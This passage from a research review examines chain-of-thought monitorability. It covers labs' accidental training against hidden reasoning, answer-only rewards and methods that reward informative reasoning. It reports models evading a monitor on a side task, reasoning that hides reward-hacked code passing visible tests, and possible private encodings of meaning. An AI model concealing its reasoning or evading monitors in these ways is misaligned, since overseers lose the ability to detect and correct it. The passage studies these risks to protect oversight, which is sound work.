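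Even then, the reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something harmful, so monitors would work about as well as before. But developers would lose early evidence about the model's goals, and as a result, later models trained on its outputs might behave worse. OpenAI's deliberate experiments don't establish whether this would happen, because they measured properties such as how confident the reasoning sounds, and training may change rare statements about goals faster or slower than it changes those properties. Redwood Research would like OpenAI to test properties more similar to statements about goals.

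The reviewer finds OpenAI's case very reasonable if the undisclosed details support it, but not at all convincing to someone who suspects OpenAI of reporting selectively.

### Anthropic's incidents

About a month earlier, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) had disclosed a similar error in the training of Claude Mythos Preview. Reward code had access to the hidden reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, which came from three areas: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and technology tasks. The update says the same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but doesn't give percentages for them. Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's analysis applies the 8% to those two models as well.

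The difference between Anthropic's 8% and OpenAI's 1.5% may not reflect the difference in how much pressure their training put on reasoning, because the runs may have differed in size and reward code can receive text without using it. In some of Anthropic's cases, though, the reward came from preference models, which would have responded to the reasoning to some extent. Anthropic does not know whether this significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

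Anthropic's other tests gave mixed results. When Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, the model did just as well, which suggests that the reasoning carried no meaning beyond what a person could read. In another test, the model had to complete a side task without a monitor noticing. It succeeded in about 3.8% of attempts with long reasoning, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. Anthropic considers it plausible that the training error affected such abilities, but Mythos Preview is also more capable in general, so the results don't show that the error caused the rise.

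Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an earlier error in the training of Opus 4.6, which exposed the reasoning in under 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end. It argues that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward functions would probably have caught the later error, which affected 8% of episodes. A random sample of 100 would miss an error that common only about once in 4,000 tries, but it would catch one affecting 0.01% of episodes only about 1% of the time. For rare errors, Redwood Research suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in a trajectory and checks whether the reward changes.

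### Monitorability under answer-only rewards

If grading reasoning can make it less informative, the obvious alternative is to reward only answers. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, February 2026) tested how this affects monitorability by training two models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, using GRPO and rewards for accuracy and format only.

Most of their tests put a hint in the question and have a monitor check the reasoning for signs that the hint influenced the model. The score is the share of influenced cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% would score 0.72. The table shows how much the score rose on science, code and general questions, averaged over the two models.

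| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All subjects | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The first column somewhat exaggerates the early gains because it takes the best checkpoint from each run, so even a score that only fluctuated would show a gain. Training the 4-billion-parameter model on science questions made it slightly less monitorable on science and much less monitorable on code. Higher accuracy did not reliably bring higher monitorability.

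Adding a final stage of instruction-following training raised the larger model's peak score from 0.54 to 0.64 and the smaller model's from 0.42 to 0.57, although these models also trained for longer in total.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to less varied responses and closer attention to the prompt, rather than to answers that depend more on the reasoning. Because the hint is in the prompt, a model that attends more closely to the prompt might do better on this test without revealing more about itself elsewhere. This also helps reconcile their result with Yu and colleagues' finding that answer rewards often made the reasoning less important to the answer, because a model can mention a hint more often while depending less on what it writes.

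OpenAI saw a similar pattern in two of its largest reinforcement learning runs, where monitorability rose early and then did not materially decline. It cautions that these are only two data points and that much larger runs could differ.

More recent findings are less encouraging. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both give models more control over their chains of thought. It predicts that chains of thought will become less useful for monitoring models as the models become more intelligent. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December by the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Leaving the reasoning ungraded therefore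 removes one source of pressure on it but does not guarantee that it stays informative.

### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

Another possibility is to train for monitorability directly. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a chain of thought for how well it predicts the output that follows it. The policy writes n responses to a prompt x, each with a chain of thought z and an output o. The reward for response i is

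rᵢ = (1 / length of oᵢ) × [log P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log(average of P(oᵢ | x, zₖ) over all n chains of thought)]

Suppose an output is one token long. The policy gives it a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or 0.98. If the probability were 0.8 after all four, the reward would be 0, because the output's own chain of thought would make it no more likely than the others did.

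The method caps the reward for chains of thought that are already among the most informative, so training concentrates on the rest. It also penalizes the policy for changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought. Without this penalty, the policy could raise its reward by giving words new private meanings.

In one test, Anwar and colleagues first trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly. A judge's rating of the model's monitorability on GPQA-Diamond fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their method recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered 42% of the loss on MMLU-Pro and 24% on AIME problems. These two results are hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's summary that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability.

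Another experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model whose programs often passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and whose reasoning had stopped revealing this. After the training, a monitor caught 37.4% of these cases, up from 1.4%, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Training the model only to write more raised the detection rate to just 3.9%. The method also made unsafe behaviour easier to predict in models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded.

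These results complicate the objection, because the method rewards the hidden reasoning itself but, unlike ordinary grading, has no judge or monitor for the model to please. The danger may therefore come less from rewarding hidden reasoning than from rewarding what a particular reader wants to see. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to conceal things selectively. The improvement can also come either from the model revealing more about the same behaviour or from it switching to behaviour that its reasoning describes better.

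Earlier attempts to reward a monitor's accuracy directly reportedly had limited and inconsistent success. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) uses a judge in one of its training methods but evaluates the results with three other models as monitors. This should make it easier to notice if the policy has learned only to satisfy that judge.

### Which text each method grades

The methods for improving reasoning differ in how directly the objection applies to them.

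| Method | What the reward looks at |
|---|---|
| RLVR and In-Context RLVR | The final answer, and sometimes the format |
| Rubrics as Rewards | The response |
| Rubric Reward Model | The written solution |
| SRaR | Numbered steps in the response, with hidden reasoning turned off |
| PRIME | The answer and the derivation in the response |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | The finished proof and the model's assessment of it |
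| RLCER | The chain of thought and the answer |
| ReCode | The reasoning and the program |
| TraceLift | The planner's reasoning, which is its whole output |
| GRPO-VPS and RLTR | The answer, and how much the reasoning trace helps to reach it |

The objection applies most directly to RLCER and ReCode, which use a learned scorer to grade the reasoning itself. It also applies to part of DeepSeek-R1's training, in which the reward model for harmlessness evaluated the reasoning as well as the summary. Rewarding harmlessness in the reasoning is a particular concern because it can discourage the statements a safety monitor looks for. GRPO-VPS and RLTR also reward the trace directly, but they measure its effect on the answer and don't use a judge to score how the reasoning looks.

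If a model has hidden reasoning, grading only the written solution leaves that reasoning ungraded. SRaR turns hidden reasoning off, so the graded steps are the only reasoning a monitor could read. TraceLift's planner also writes only the reasoning it is graded on.

Even when a model does think privately, rewards for its responses can affect its hidden reasoning. Korbak and colleagues point out that training a model to make its responses look good may also change how it thinks in private, because some of the same weights may produce both. In Redwood Research's post on Anthropic, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Claude models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. He thinks a likelier main cause than the accidental grading is that Claude does not distinguish strongly between its reasoning and its output, so training on one affects the other.

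Grading can also affect a model's reasoning indirectly, through training on older models' text. Early in Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic used transcripts from earlier Claude models. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Redwood Research thinks it very plausible that such inherited habits and spillover from responses matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI.

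A reward for valid proofs should cause less spillover than a reward for pleasant or harmless-looking responses, because hiding something rarely helps a model earn reward for a proof. This is a conjecture, since the published results for these methods mostly concern accuracy and soundness. Developers could test it by measuring monitorability before and after training on written solutions, as Xiong and colleagues did for answer rewards.
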